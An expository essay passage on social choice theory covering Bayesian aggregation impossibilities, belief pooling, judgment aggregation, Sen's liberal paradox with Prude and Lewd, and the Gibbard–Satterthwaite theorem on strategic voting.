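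Mongin and Pivato sketch the algebra with two states. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto principle makes social value a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities, with positive weights *a* and *b*. Let *p* be Ann's probability of state 1, *r* Ben's and *q* society's. Leaving out a constant, a prospect that gives *x*₁ in state 1 and *x*₂ in state 2 must satisfy

*qW*(*x*₁) + (1 − *q*)*W*(*x*₂) = *apU*_Ann(*x*₁) + *a*(1 − *p*)*U*_Ann(*x*₂) + *brU*_Ben(*x*₁) + *b*(1 − *r*)*U*_Ben(*x*₂).

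The left side has one term for each state, and the right side has one for each person in each state. The two sides must be equal for every choice of *x*₁ and *x*₂. If we fix *x*₂ and vary *x*₁, society must rank the results in state 1 by *apU*_Ann + *brU*_Ben. If we fix *x*₁ and vary *x*₂, it must rank the results in state 2 by *a*(1 − *p*)*U*_Ann + *b*(1 − *r*)*U*_Ben. State independence requires these two rankings to be the same. When Ann's and Ben's utilities differ, the ratio of her weight to his must be the same in both states, so *p*/*r* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is true only if *p* = *r*.

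In the lawsuit, with *a* = *b* = 1, the sum gives Ann's utility a weight of 0.6 if she wins and 0.4 if she loses, and Ben's a weight of 0.4 if she wins and 0.6 if she loses. The winner's utility therefore always gets 50% more weight than the loser's, only because the winner was the one who expected that outcome. This extra weight makes a loss of 5 look like a gain.

The equation can hold in two special cases. If Ann and Ben have the same probabilities, we can factor these out, which leaves a weighted sum of utilities. If they have the same utilities, we can factor those out, which leaves a weighted average of probabilities. Setting *a* or *b* to zero would also work, but it would make the other person a dictator. Mongin found that weaker versions of the Pareto principle also lead to a dictator, apart from some special cases.

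Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had proved a similar impossibility result in a different way in 1979. They looked for a rule that combines people's beliefs and values separately, and used a version of Arrow's independence condition. Mongin's theorem needs only one profile, so Little and Samuelson's complaint about comparing different profiles doesn't apply to it.

### Would weaker axioms help?

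The sure-thing principle is the most disputed of Savage's axioms, but the conflict remains if we replace it with statewise dominance, which says only that a prospect is better if its consequence is better in every state. Someone who judges results by their total can reject the lawsuit by dominance alone, since the total is lower whoever wins. Dominance is very hard to give up, and many of the theories economists have proposed in place of expected utility include it.

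Some of these theories allow for people who can't settle on a single probability and use a set of probabilities instead. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, showed that for a very large class of such preferences, if people's tastes are varied enough, society can respect the Pareto principle only if everybody, society included, maximises expected utility with the same probabilities. Respecting the Pareto principle can therefore be impossible even when two people have identical beliefs, if they handle uncertainty in one of these other ways.

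We could instead drop state independence for society, which there are good reasons to doubt. Mongin and Pivato point out that an observer who normally cares about the distribution of income might stop caring if global warming had nearly destroyed life on earth. Society could then add up Ann's and Ben's expected utilities, and let its weights vary with the state. But it would no longer have definite beliefs. If utilities may depend on the state, we can double a state's probability, halve all the utilities in it, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 without changing any choice. So we couldn't tell whether society favours the lawsuit because it thinks Ann is likely to win or because it cares more about her when she does.

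In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin considered a compromise that lets utilities depend on the state but recovers definite beliefs from further information about what people would prefer if they had certain other probabilities. The impossibility then returns, although the proof needs stronger technical assumptions and covers only some of the states. It seems that state-dependent utilities let society avoid the conflict only if it has no identifiable beliefs.

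### Judging before or after the facts are known

The other premise is the ex ante Pareto principle. The ex post version requires society to respect unanimous preferences only when people compare consequences as if they already knew the state. Before the judgement, Ann and Ben agree about suing, but they don't agree about either result.

An observer who keeps only the ex post principle bases probabilities on the best available evidence and uses people's utilities to value the results. The argument for this is that people have authority over their own values but not over the facts. Nobody can show that Ann is mistaken to want the land, but a lawyer might show that her case is weak, and it would be strange if society had to treat it as strong because she thinks it is.

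The drawback is that the observer may override people who agree about everything. Suppose all the residents think the chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000, and each would lose 300 units of utility in one. They all oppose a levee that would lower each resident's utility by 1 unit, because they expect it to prevent an average loss of only 0.3 units each. An observer who puts the chance at 1 in 100 expects it to prevent a loss of 3 units each, and so favours it. The residents' unanimity isn't spurious, since they share both their beliefs and their aims. If the observer has better evidence, the levee is probably a good idea, but a council that built it against everyone's wishes would need more than confidence in its own forecast to justify doing so.

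Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse raised the deeper objection that what we call a consequence is always an uncertain prospect under a more detailed description. If we describe the options only as "split the land" and "go to court", going to court is a consequence that both Ann and Ben value at 2, so an ex post observer approves of it. Once we add who wins, the total is −5 and the observer disapproves. But winning is itself an uncertain prospect, because the land might flood or a developer might want it, and a fuller description could reverse the judgement again. In Mongin and Pivato's account, the three philosophers conclude that the ex ante principle has no real rival. An ex post observer could answer that we should keep adding detail until no relevant disagreement about the facts is left, which is a sensible aim but one that nobody is likely to reach.

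Someone who keeps only the ex ante principle avoids this difficulty and never overrides a unanimous preference. But she has to approve of the lawsuit even though she knows that, as soon as the judge rules, she will think the outcome is bad by the same standard of total utility.

She might be confusing whether people should be allowed to do something with whether it makes them better off. Gilboa and colleagues object only to treating the duellists' agreement as society's reason for the duel, not to the duel itself. Likewise, a town may have good reasons to let Ann and Ben sue each other, such as their right to a hearing, without believing the lawsuit makes them better off.

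### Adding utilities and averaging beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues proposed limiting the Pareto principle to prospects that depend only on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. This excludes the lawsuit and the duel but still covers a bet on a coin that everyone considers fair. Savage had noted that people with very different opinions agree about well-made gambling equipment, so there should be plenty of these prospects.

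This restricted principle has surprisingly strong consequences. If everyone including society satisfies Savage's axioms, with a technical strengthening, society's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. The first part is Harsanyi's theorem, applied to the prospects with agreed probabilities. To see where the second part comes from, suppose that everyone gives an event a probability of one half. They are then indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues prove that this is enough to fix society's probability of every event as the same weighted average of individual probabilities. (Further conditions are necessary to rule out negative weights.)

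With equal weights, society thinks that Ann and Ben each have a 50% chance of winning in court, so it expects a total of −5 from going to court and prefers to split the land. Belief weights may differ from utility weights, so society can trust a hydrologist's opinion more without caring more about her welfare. But each person has one belief weight for all events, so society can't rely mainly on the hydrologist for floods and mainly on a doctor for epidemics, even though a sensible council would do so.

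Averaging can also lose information. Mongin and Pivato give three probabilities that fit the following story. One of the town's three water pipes is leaking. Ann and Ben start with the same beliefs, and each then inspects a pipe without telling the other:

| Probability that the leak is in | Pipe 1 | Pipe 2 | Pipe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at first | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Ann, after finding pipe 3 sound | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
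| Ben, after finding pipe 1 sound | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

One of three pipes is leaking, and a repair crew has time either to replace pipes 1 and 3 or to dig up pipe 2. Everyone's utility is 100 if the crew stops the leak and 0 if it doesn't. Ann and Ben both assign the first plan an expected utility of 96 and the second an expected utility of 4. They agree on each plan's chance of success, so even the restricted Pareto principle requires society to prefer the first plan. But pipes 1 and 3 are both sound, so the leak must be in pipe 2 and the first plan will fail.

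In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call this "complementary ignorance", a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato. They add that the observer has no excuse for the mistake. Anyone who knows enough about Ann's and Ben's beliefs to apply the restricted principle can see from the zeros in the table which pipe each person has ruled out.

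The same problem arises when nobody is certain of anything. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, show that people overlook how two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose 1 person in 100 has a disease, and each of two independent tests is ten times as likely to be positive for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. One positive result raises the probability to about 9%, and two raise it to about 50%. If Ann has seen only the first positive result and Ben only the second, both will say 9%. Averaging their opinions gives 9% again, although their combined evidence supports about 50%.

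### Other ways to combine beliefs

Dietrich found that averages go wrong even when everyone learns the same thing. In a version of the duel, the first man may be stronger, the second man may be stronger, or the second man may have a better weapon, in which case he would win. Both men then learn that the weapons are equal:

| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed | First man's chance once the weapons prove equal |
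|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man's belief | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Second man's belief | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Geometric average | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

A group that started with the averages in the third row ought to conclude that the first man's chance is now 0.50/(0.50 + 0.10) = 0.83. But the average of the two men's new beliefs is 0.72. The group's new beliefs don't follow from its old beliefs and the news, so it may abandon a plan for no good reason. With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the group should favour a duel if the first man's chance is above 0.8, so it would favour one at 0.83 but not at 0.72.

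The geometric average avoids this. For two people with equal weights, we multiply their probabilities for each state, take the square root, and rescale the results so they add up to 1. The result is the same whether we combine the beliefs before or after the news. Dietrich proved that, with at least three states, a continuous rule that always updates correctly must add utilities and combine beliefs geometrically. He needed the Pareto principle only for cases where people agree on all probabilities.

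The geometric average also identifies the leaking pipe, because Ben's zero rules out pipe 1 and Ann's zero rules out pipe 3. This is an advantage, but it also means that one person who is wrongly certain can make society certain too. The geometric average doesn't help with the disease either, since the average of 9% and 9% is still 9%. Dietrich's condition concerns news that everybody receives, whereas each test result is known to only one person. To combine the test results correctly, society has to know how Ann and Ben reached their opinions.

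Pivato and Tchouante conclude that no single theorem should settle both how to weigh people's interests and what to believe. The first is an ethical problem, while the second is a problem about evidence, for which different methods suit different situations. They apply the Pareto principle only to prospects about which people with very different beliefs come arbitrarily close to agreeing. For instance, Ann and Ben may disagree strongly about next summer's average temperature, but both will think its sixth decimal digit is about as likely to be odd as even. Pivato and Tchouante use bets on later and later digits to derive a weighted sum of utilities, without restricting society's beliefs.

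They deal with beliefs in a separate, second condition, which covers only prospects with two possible results that everybody ranks the same way. If everyone maximises expected utility, this condition leads back to a weighted average of beliefs. The two repair plans are prospects of this kind, so anyone who accepts the condition will still replace the wrong pipes. But one can accept the first theorem without the second, and this seems the most promising way out so far. It preserves Harsanyi's conclusion about utilities, though the doubts about what those utilities measure remain, and it leaves society free to ask Ann and Ben what they saw.

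### Yes-or-no judgements

Courts and committees often have to state what they believe without attaching probabilities. Legal scholars noticed in the 1980s that this too can produce contradictions. In an example that List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take from that work, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Three judges vote:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
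|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but different majorities find that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. He wins if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them.

List and Pettit proved that the fault extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that turn every possible combination of consistent individual judgements into a collective set that is complete, consistent and includes whatever follows from it. No such rule can treat all people alike and also treat all propositions alike. Treating propositions alike, which they call systematicity, means that the group's answer on each proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same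 way for every proposition.

The judges' votes are enough to prove this for three people. If the rule treats people and propositions alike, only the number of people who accept a proposition can matter. Two judges accept "there was a contract", two accept "there was a breach" and two accept "there were not both". If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three propositions, which contradict one another. If two votes aren't enough, it rejects all three. Rejecting the last commits it to accepting that there were both a contract and a breach, and therefore that there was a contract, which it has also rejected. For any other group of two or more, we can find votes that give these three propositions equal support, and the same argument applies.

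The result closely resembles Arrow's theorem, and List and Pettit (2004) compare the two in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Systematicity resembles the neutrality that Samuelson found abhorrent, because it ignores what a proposition is about. Dietrich and List (2009) explain in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* that later research has worked out which sets of propositions allow a group to meet requirements closer to Arrow's, including non-dictatorship.

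Some ways to avoid inconsistent majority judgments are familiar as well. One works when the judges' views are similar enough that we can line the judges up so that, on every proposition, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle, who is consistent. Another is to let one person decide, at least when the votes conflict.

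The most common remedy is to give up systematicity and let some propositions settle the others. A court, for example, might vote on the premises alone. This produces a reasoned judgement, but it can depart far from what people want, as List and Pettit show. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. The first doubts that the device works, the second that the danger is serious, and the third that they can afford it. Each premise passes by two to one, so voting on the premises commits them to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

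Like Ann and Ben, the workers agree on a decision but not on the reasons for it, so their unanimity may not deserve much respect. Yet the vote on premises isn't clearly more reliable. If each of the three majorities has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%. A yes-or-no vote doesn't show this, because it records a "yes" whether a premise is almost certain or only fairly likely.

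## Can a society respect both individual rights and unanimous preferences?

The three workers' shared opposition to the sacrifice carried less weight because they disagreed about the facts behind it. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that the Pareto principle conflicts with even a very small amount of individual liberty, a problem with unanimity that involves no disagreement about facts. Rights in his theorem conflict with a preference that everyone shares, whereas Peter's rights, when Paul beat him, conflicted with total welfare, which is a controversial standard.

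### One book and two readers

Sen imagined two men, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. One of them can read it, or neither can:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude doesn't want to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy having Prude read it even more. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a description of Lewd as a man whose "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption".

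Now suppose that what people read is their own business.

- If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's preference should count. Society therefore prefers that nobody read it.
- If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, only Lewd's preference should count. Society therefore prefers that Lewd read it.
- Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle society does too.

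Society now prefers nobody reading the book to Prude reading it, Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, and Lewd reading it to nobody reading it, so whichever option it chooses, it prefers another. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) describes a planner who respects both men's rights but ignores their shared preference for Prude to have the book rather than Lewd. The planner gives it to Lewd.

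### The proof

As in the proof of Arrow's theorem, a person is decisive over two options if society always follows that person's preference between them. An essay on the website Mapping Ignorance illustrates this with one of Sen's own examples, the right to choose whether to sleep on your back or your belly. Sen's condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of options. He required two because a dictatorship would satisfy the condition if it required only one.

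According to the theorem, no aggregation rule can accept every profile, avoid cycles of strict preference, and satisfy both the Pareto principle and minimal liberalism. To prove it, suppose Ann and Ben are the two decisive people. Their pairs can overlap in three ways:

- Both are decisive over *x* and *y*. If Ann prefers *x* and Ben prefers *y*, society must prefer each option to the other.
- Ann is decisive over *x* and *y*, and Ben over *y* and *z*. Let Ann rank them *z*, *x*, *y* and Ben *y*, *z*, *x*, and let everyone else prefer *z* to *x*. Society prefers *x* to *y* because Ann does, *y* to *z* because Ben does, and *z* to *x* because everyone does.
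- Ann is decisive over *x* and *y*, and Ben over *z* and *w*. Let Ann rank them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* and Ben *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*, and let everyone else prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*. Society prefers *x* to *y* because of Ann, *y* to *z* by the Pareto principle, *z* to *w* because of Ben, and *w* to *x* by the Pareto principle.

Each case ends in a contradiction or a cycle. ∎

The book is an example of the second case, in which "nobody reads it" is the option that the two pairs share.

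The proof doesn't need Arrow's independence condition because it never compares two profiles, so a town can't escape the problem by adopting the Borda count, which violates that condition. A decisive person's ranking of two options does settle society's ranking of them regardless of anything else, but only for pairs that are that person's business. The theorem also doesn't require a full social ordering. Sen's earlier rule, which treats every disagreement as a tie, met all of Arrow's conditions except full transitivity, but it fails here because Lewd's objection would turn Prude's decision about his own reading into a tie.

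Information about welfare doesn't help either, because minimal liberalism and the Pareto principle settle all three comparisons regardless of how much anyone gains or loses. The conflict would remain even if a judge learned that Lewd would gain a great deal from Prude reading the book and that Prude would hardly suffer.

### A society without busybodies

The theorem requires a rule that works for every profile, including those in which people take a strong interest in each other's affairs. In 1975 Julian Blau proposed excluding such "meddlesome" preferences. Prude and Lewd both have them. Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but he minds Lewd reading it more than he minds reading it himself. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, but he would like it even more if Prude read it.

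If either man cared more about his own reading than about the other's, the cycle would disappear. Suppose Lewd's first choice is to read the book himself. The two men then disagree about which of them should read it, so the Pareto principle doesn't rank those two outcomes. Society can put Lewd reading the book first, nobody reading it second and Prude reading it third.

Restricting preferences to a single peak was plausible for a park budget, but excluding meddlers is harder to justify, because people mostly need rights when others object to what they want to do. Sen made this point against two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, who saw no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choices affect other people's welfare. In his reply, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), Sen objected that liberalism would then demand nothing beyond the Pareto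 principle. If nobody opposes what Ann wants to do, the Pareto principle already supports her, and if somebody does, this kind of liberalism gives her no support. Sen called it an "empty box". He thought the typical problem for a liberal was a person who wants to read a book, wear a dress or express a view when others, perhaps everyone else, think they shouldn't.

Saari and Petron (2019) suggest a less drastic limit, under which people are decisive only if their choices don't impose "strong negative externalities", or serious harm, on others. They interpret Sen's cycles as signs of such harm. In the example, Prude's refusal to read the book moves Lewd from his best outcome to his worst, and Lewd's decision to read it does the same to Prude. Serious harm to others is a good reason to limit a right to play loud music at night, but the only harm in the example is each man's feeling about what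 the other reads. If such feelings can cancel a right, the most intolerant people will have the most control over others.

### Rights that do not rank anything

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that Sen was wrong to treat a right as placing one outcome above another in a social ranking. A right, he argued, lets its holder fix some feature of the world, and society may then rank only the possibilities that are left. Once Prude has decided not to read the book and Lewd has decided to read it, only one possibility is left. Society may consistently think it would be better if Prude read the book, because it has no authority to act on that judgement.

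This removes the contradiction by distinguishing which outcome is best from who may decide. Cat made the same distinction when she believed that the clinic would be better for the town but that the town ought to build the library. Both men would still prefer another outcome to the one they get, and Nozick simply answers that rights come first.

Suzumura traces a line of later work to Nozick's remark, including that of Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden, who described rights as permitted actions in a game form. A game form lists the players, the actions each can take and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not the players' preferences. Ann's right to choose her religion, for example, means that she may practise any of several religions and that other people may not punish her for her choice.

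Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argued that this describes many rights better than Sen's condition does. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, discuss their main example, in which two people each own a white shirt and a blue one and may wear either. With Ann and Ben as the two people, the preferences are:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
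|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | both wear white | both wear blue | Ann white, Ben blue | Ann blue, Ben white |
| Ben | Ann white, Ben blue | Ann blue, Ben white | both wear white | both wear blue |

They dress at the same time, and neither knows what the other wants. Suppose both are cautious and choose the shirt whose worst possible outcome is less bad. For each of them, the worst outcome of wearing white is their third choice, and the worst outcome of wearing blue is their last, so both wear white. But Ben prefers to wear blue when Ann wears white. If he is decisive between that outcome and the one where both wear white, society must not end up with both in white. Sen's condition therefore implies that Ben's right was violated, even though nobody stopped him from wearing blue.

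If both were optimists and each chose the shirt whose best possible result was better, Ann would wear white and Ben blue. The outcome would change even though their preferences and their shirts stayed the same. An aggregation rule must give the same result whenever the profile is the same, so no such rule can describe what happens when Ann and Ben dress themselves.

Pattanaik and Xu point out that Sen's condition works well if Ann owns only a white shirt and Ben knows it, because he will then wear blue, as the condition requires. The problem is applying the same verdict when Ann can also choose her shirt. It is reasonable to expect this consistency from a planner, but not from two people who act separately.

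Gibbard had found a related difficulty in 1974. Suppose Ann only wants their shirts to match and Ben only wants them to differ. Suppose also that when two outcomes differ only in one person's shirt, society must rank them as that person does. If both wear white, society must prefer that Ben change to blue. It must then prefer that Ann change to blue, then that Ben change back to white, and then that Ann change back too, which returns them to where they started. The two rights therefore produce a cycle even without the Pareto principle. A game form avoids the contradiction because each person simply chooses a shirt, and one of them doesn't get the outcome they wanted.

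Sen replied that liberty involves more than choosing one's own actions. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient as the patient would have wanted respects the patient's liberty, even though the patient does nothing. Motives are also hard to represent in game forms. Pattanaik and Xu note that an employer may be entitled to fire Ann, but not for her religion. We can capture this by forbidding any plan to fire her if she practises one religion and keep her if she practises another, but we forbid such plans because they reveal the employer's motive.

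### Does the bad outcome return?

With only one copy of the book, the two men can't both decide freely what to read. Pattanaik and Xu compare the example to a planner's problem of assigning a single object to one of several people. To turn it into a game, we can give each man his own copy. Suppose Prude loses 1 unit of utility if he reads it and 2 if Lewd does, while Lewd gains 1 if he reads it and 2 if Prude does. These numbers fit their original rankings. Here are the payoffs, with Prude's first:

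| | Lewd doesn't read | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | −1, 2 | −3, 3 |
| Prude doesn't read | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

Whatever the other does, Prude is better off by 1 if he doesn't read, and Lewd is better off by 1 if he does. So Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, which gives Prude −2 and Lewd 1. Both would do better if only Prude read, which would give Prude −1 and Lewd 2. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which Prude cooperates by reading and Lewd by not reading.

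Treating rights as permitted actions therefore avoids an inconsistent social ranking, but people who exercise their rights may still reach an outcome that they all like less than another. *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) gives conditions on the game form under which this happens, for several definitions of equilibrium.

### Trading rights away

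An obvious remedy is a deal in which Prude agrees to read the book if Lewd agrees not to. Each would gain 1 unit compared with the equilibrium. In 1974 Gibbard built this idea into the social ranking by letting a right lapse when using it would backfire. In the original example, Prude can insist that nobody reading the book is better than his reading it. But Lewd can then use his own right to rank his reading it above nobody reading it, and Prude would rather read the book himself than have Lewd read it. So Prude waives his right, and society ranks Prude reading it first, Lewd reading it second and nobody reading it last. This removes the cycle and gives both men an outcome they prefer to Lewd reading the book. In *Is a paretian liberal really impossible* (1975), Bernholz continued a year-old debate with Sen about whether people could resolve the conflict by exchanging rights.

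*Lewd and Prude* describes Prude's reading the book as the two men's "joint first preference", which overstates how much Prude likes the deal. His first preference is that nobody read the book. He would accept the deal only because Lewd will otherwise read it, just as the result of Nash's bargaining depends on what happens if talks fail.

Sen doubted that the two men would make such a contract. Lewd might like the idea of Prude reading the novel and still think that what Prude reads is none of his business, and so not something to bargain over. Gibbard's rule would waive Prude's right even if neither man wanted a deal, because the waiver follows from their preferences.

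Sen also doubted that they would keep the contract. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude gains by not reading it, and he could turn the pages while thinking about something else. Someone would have to watch him in his own home to check that he was paying attention. A contract is much easier to enforce if Ben sells Ann a right to cross his garden, since both can see whether she crosses it. Trade works well for rights of that sort, but less well for the private matters Sen had in mind.

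### Which unanimous preferences should count?

Sen's own answer was to limit the Pareto principle. Prude and Lewd would both rather Prude read the book than Lewd, but only because each is thinking about the other's life. Prude wants to protect Lewd from the book, and Lewd wants to see Prude corrupted. Sen suggested that people who respect each other's rights may not want all their preferences to count in a social decision. If Lewd sets aside his wish about Prude's reading, the Pareto principle no longer requires society to prefer Prude's reading to Lewd's, and society can rank Lewd's reading first, nobody's second and Prude's third.

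This resembles the case against spurious unanimity, in which Ann and Ben both wanted a lawsuit because each expected to win, and at least one of them had to be overconfident. But Prude and Lewd have made no factual mistake, so any objection to their shared preference has to be moral.

The difficulty is deciding which preferences to exclude. If Ann wants Cat to see a doctor, her preference is about Cat's life, but ignoring it seems wrong if Cat wants to see one too. Sen's suggestion partly avoids this difficulty by letting people decide which of their own preferences to set aside, but it fails if nobody is willing to set any aside. A judge who overrules them needs a theory of which wishes deserve weight, and the Pareto principle seemed attractive partly because it needed no such theory.

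### Freedom that does not depend on goodwill

Pattanaik and Xu give another example, about a woman in an orthodox society who has just gained the legal right to go out alone. Her husband isn't allowed to punish her for going out, but he will if she does. If she stays at home, they each get a payoff of 100. If she goes out and he punishes her, he gets 80 and she gets 10. If she goes out and he doesn't punish her, he gets 60 and she gets 40. She would therefore stay at home even without his threat, and Pattanaik and Xu conclude that he hasn't violated her right. But if she would get 120 from going out unpunished, his threat is what keeps her at home, and he has violated her right. In both cases she stays at home and he plans to punish her if she goes out, so we need to know her preferences to tell the cases apart.

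The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom supports a different verdict. In this theory, people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The woman is then unfree in both cases, because what she can do depends on her husband's wishes.

Pettit suggested that his republican idea of freedom had parallels with Sen's. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, defines republican freedom formally and finds it very similar to minimal liberalism. It therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle in much the same way. List adds that a republican can't easily escape the conflict by restricting the domain of preferences. Under such a restriction, people might be free only while their neighbours happened to be tolerant, and republicans want freedom that doesn't depend on others' goodwill.

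### Does it matter to liberals?

Some philosophers doubt that the theorem matters much to liberalism. A liberal can say that nobody may force Prude to read the book or stop Lewd from reading it, and need not rank the three outcomes or promise to bring about whatever everyone prefers. The two men may make a deal if they want to, and there is nothing to correct if they don't. Sen did not think it crucial whether the people who accept his condition are best described as liberals.

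The theorem is more troubling for people who support free markets on the grounds that markets both respect individual choice and leave no change that everyone would prefer. The standard proof of the second claim assumes that people care only about their own consumption, which excludes Prude and Lewd.

It also creates a problem for an ethical judge who thinks that unanimous preferences should always prevail. Such a judge has to say that it would be better for Prude to read a book he hates than for Lewd to read a book he likes, because Prude fears for Lewd's morals and Lewd would enjoy corrupting Prude.

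## Can a voting rule make honesty everyone's best strategy?

A judge who wants to give weight to Prude's and Lewd's preferences has to find out what they are. Sen's theorem, like Arrow's, starts from people's true preferences, but a town has only what its residents report, and they may lie if that would get them a better result. Jean-Charles de Borda, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed the Borda count, had no real answer to this problem. He said that his scheme was "only intended for honest men", according to Dowding and van Hees's *In Praise of Manipulation* (2006).

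### Ann's vote for the library

In the town's two-stage vote, the park faces the library, and the winner faces the clinic. Ann did better by voting for the library in the first round, because honest votes would have led to the clinic, her worst result.

Under the other two agendas, Ben or Cat has the same kind of motive:

| First vote | Winner faces | Result if all vote honestly | Result if all look ahead | Who votes against their own ranking |
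|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park or library | clinic | clinic | library | Ann |
| Library or clinic | park | park | clinic | Ben |
| Clinic or park | library | library | park | Cat |

Even if the residents look ahead, whoever writes the agenda can still control the outcome. Each building wins under one of the three agendas, so an agenda-setter who wants the clinic only has to guess whether residents will vote honestly or look ahead.

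### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. The two-stage vote isn't strategy-proof. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any rule is. Their theorem covers rules that accept every profile and always choose exactly one option, without using chance. If such a rule is strategy-proof and at least three options can win, it has a dictator, someone who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

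Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a more general result about any method of turning people's actions into an outcome. Unless the method has a dictator or at most two possible outcomes, it can't always give every player a dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the other players do. Asking for grades instead of rankings therefore doesn't prevent strategic voting, although it helped with Arrow's theorem. When Ann, Ben and Cat graded the three buildings, the library won with a median of "good". If Ann had called the library "terrible" instead of "good", its median would have dropped to "poor" and the park, her favourite, would have won.

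The proof for rankings uses Arrow's theorem. It is shorter if we assume that nobody is indifferent between any two options and that every option can win.

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) starts by showing that a strategy-proof rule must be monotonic. This means that a winning option must still win after people change their rankings, as long as each person still ranks it above every option they ranked it above before. Suppose the clinic wins, Ann makes a change of this kind, and the library wins instead.

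- If Ann's old ranking was her true one, she could have got the library by submitting the new one. Since she must not gain by this, the old ranking has the clinic above the library.
- The new ranking then has the clinic above the library too. If it is Ann's true ranking, she can submit the old one and get the clinic, which she prefers. So the rule isn't strategy-proof.

The same holds for any number of people, because their rankings can be changed one at a time. The town's two-stage vote fails the test because the clinic stops winning when Ann moves the library above the park, even though she still ranks the clinic last.

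Next, an option *x* must win if everyone ranks it first. It wins in some profile, and it keeps winning if we move it to the top of every ranking and then rearrange the other options. So *y* can't win if everyone prefers *x* to *y*. If *y* did win, it would still win after we moved *x* to the top of every ranking, but then *x* must win.

We can now construct a social ranking. To compare *x* and *y*, we move both to the top of everyone's ranking without changing which of the two each person prefers. One of them must win, and we say society prefers it. By monotonicity, the result depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*, which is Arrow's independence condition. Weak Pareto also holds. To rule out cycles, we move any three options to the top, keeping each person's order among them. If *x* wins, it still wins when we lower either of the other two to third place in everyone's ranking,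 so society prefers *x* to both. No three options can therefore form a cycle, so the social ranking is transitive.

This ranking meets Arrow's other conditions, so it must have a dictator. Suppose the original rule ever chose *y* when the dictator's favourite was *x*. If we moved both to the top of everyone's ranking, *y* would still win, and society would prefer *y* to *x* against the dictator's wishes. So the rule always chooses the dictator's favourite. ∎

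Gibbard's original proof also relied on Arrow's theorem. Reny shows that a single argument proves both results, and *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) derives one from the other in a form that a computer can check.

### Does it matter if people vote strategically?

When people manipulate a voting rule, it combines the preferences they report rather than the ones they hold. If Ann votes for the library in the first round, the town records a majority for the library over the park, although a majority prefers the park. Riker concluded that, since strategic votes might lie behind any result, no result can count as the will of the people, even if they agreed beforehand to accept whatever their rule produced.

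Strategic voters also benefit from knowing what others want. Suppose Cat's true favourite were the park, followed by the clinic. The park would then win if everyone voted honestly, and Ann would lose her first choice by voting for the library. Ann therefore needs to know Cat's ranking before she votes. Cat, who actually prefers the clinic, gains if she can convince Ann that the park is Cat's favourite, because Ann will then vote honestly and the clinic will win.

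Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, add that a candidate most people like may lose only because nobody expects others to vote for them. The vote count then understates the candidate's popularity, so voters are likely to make the same mistake at the next election.

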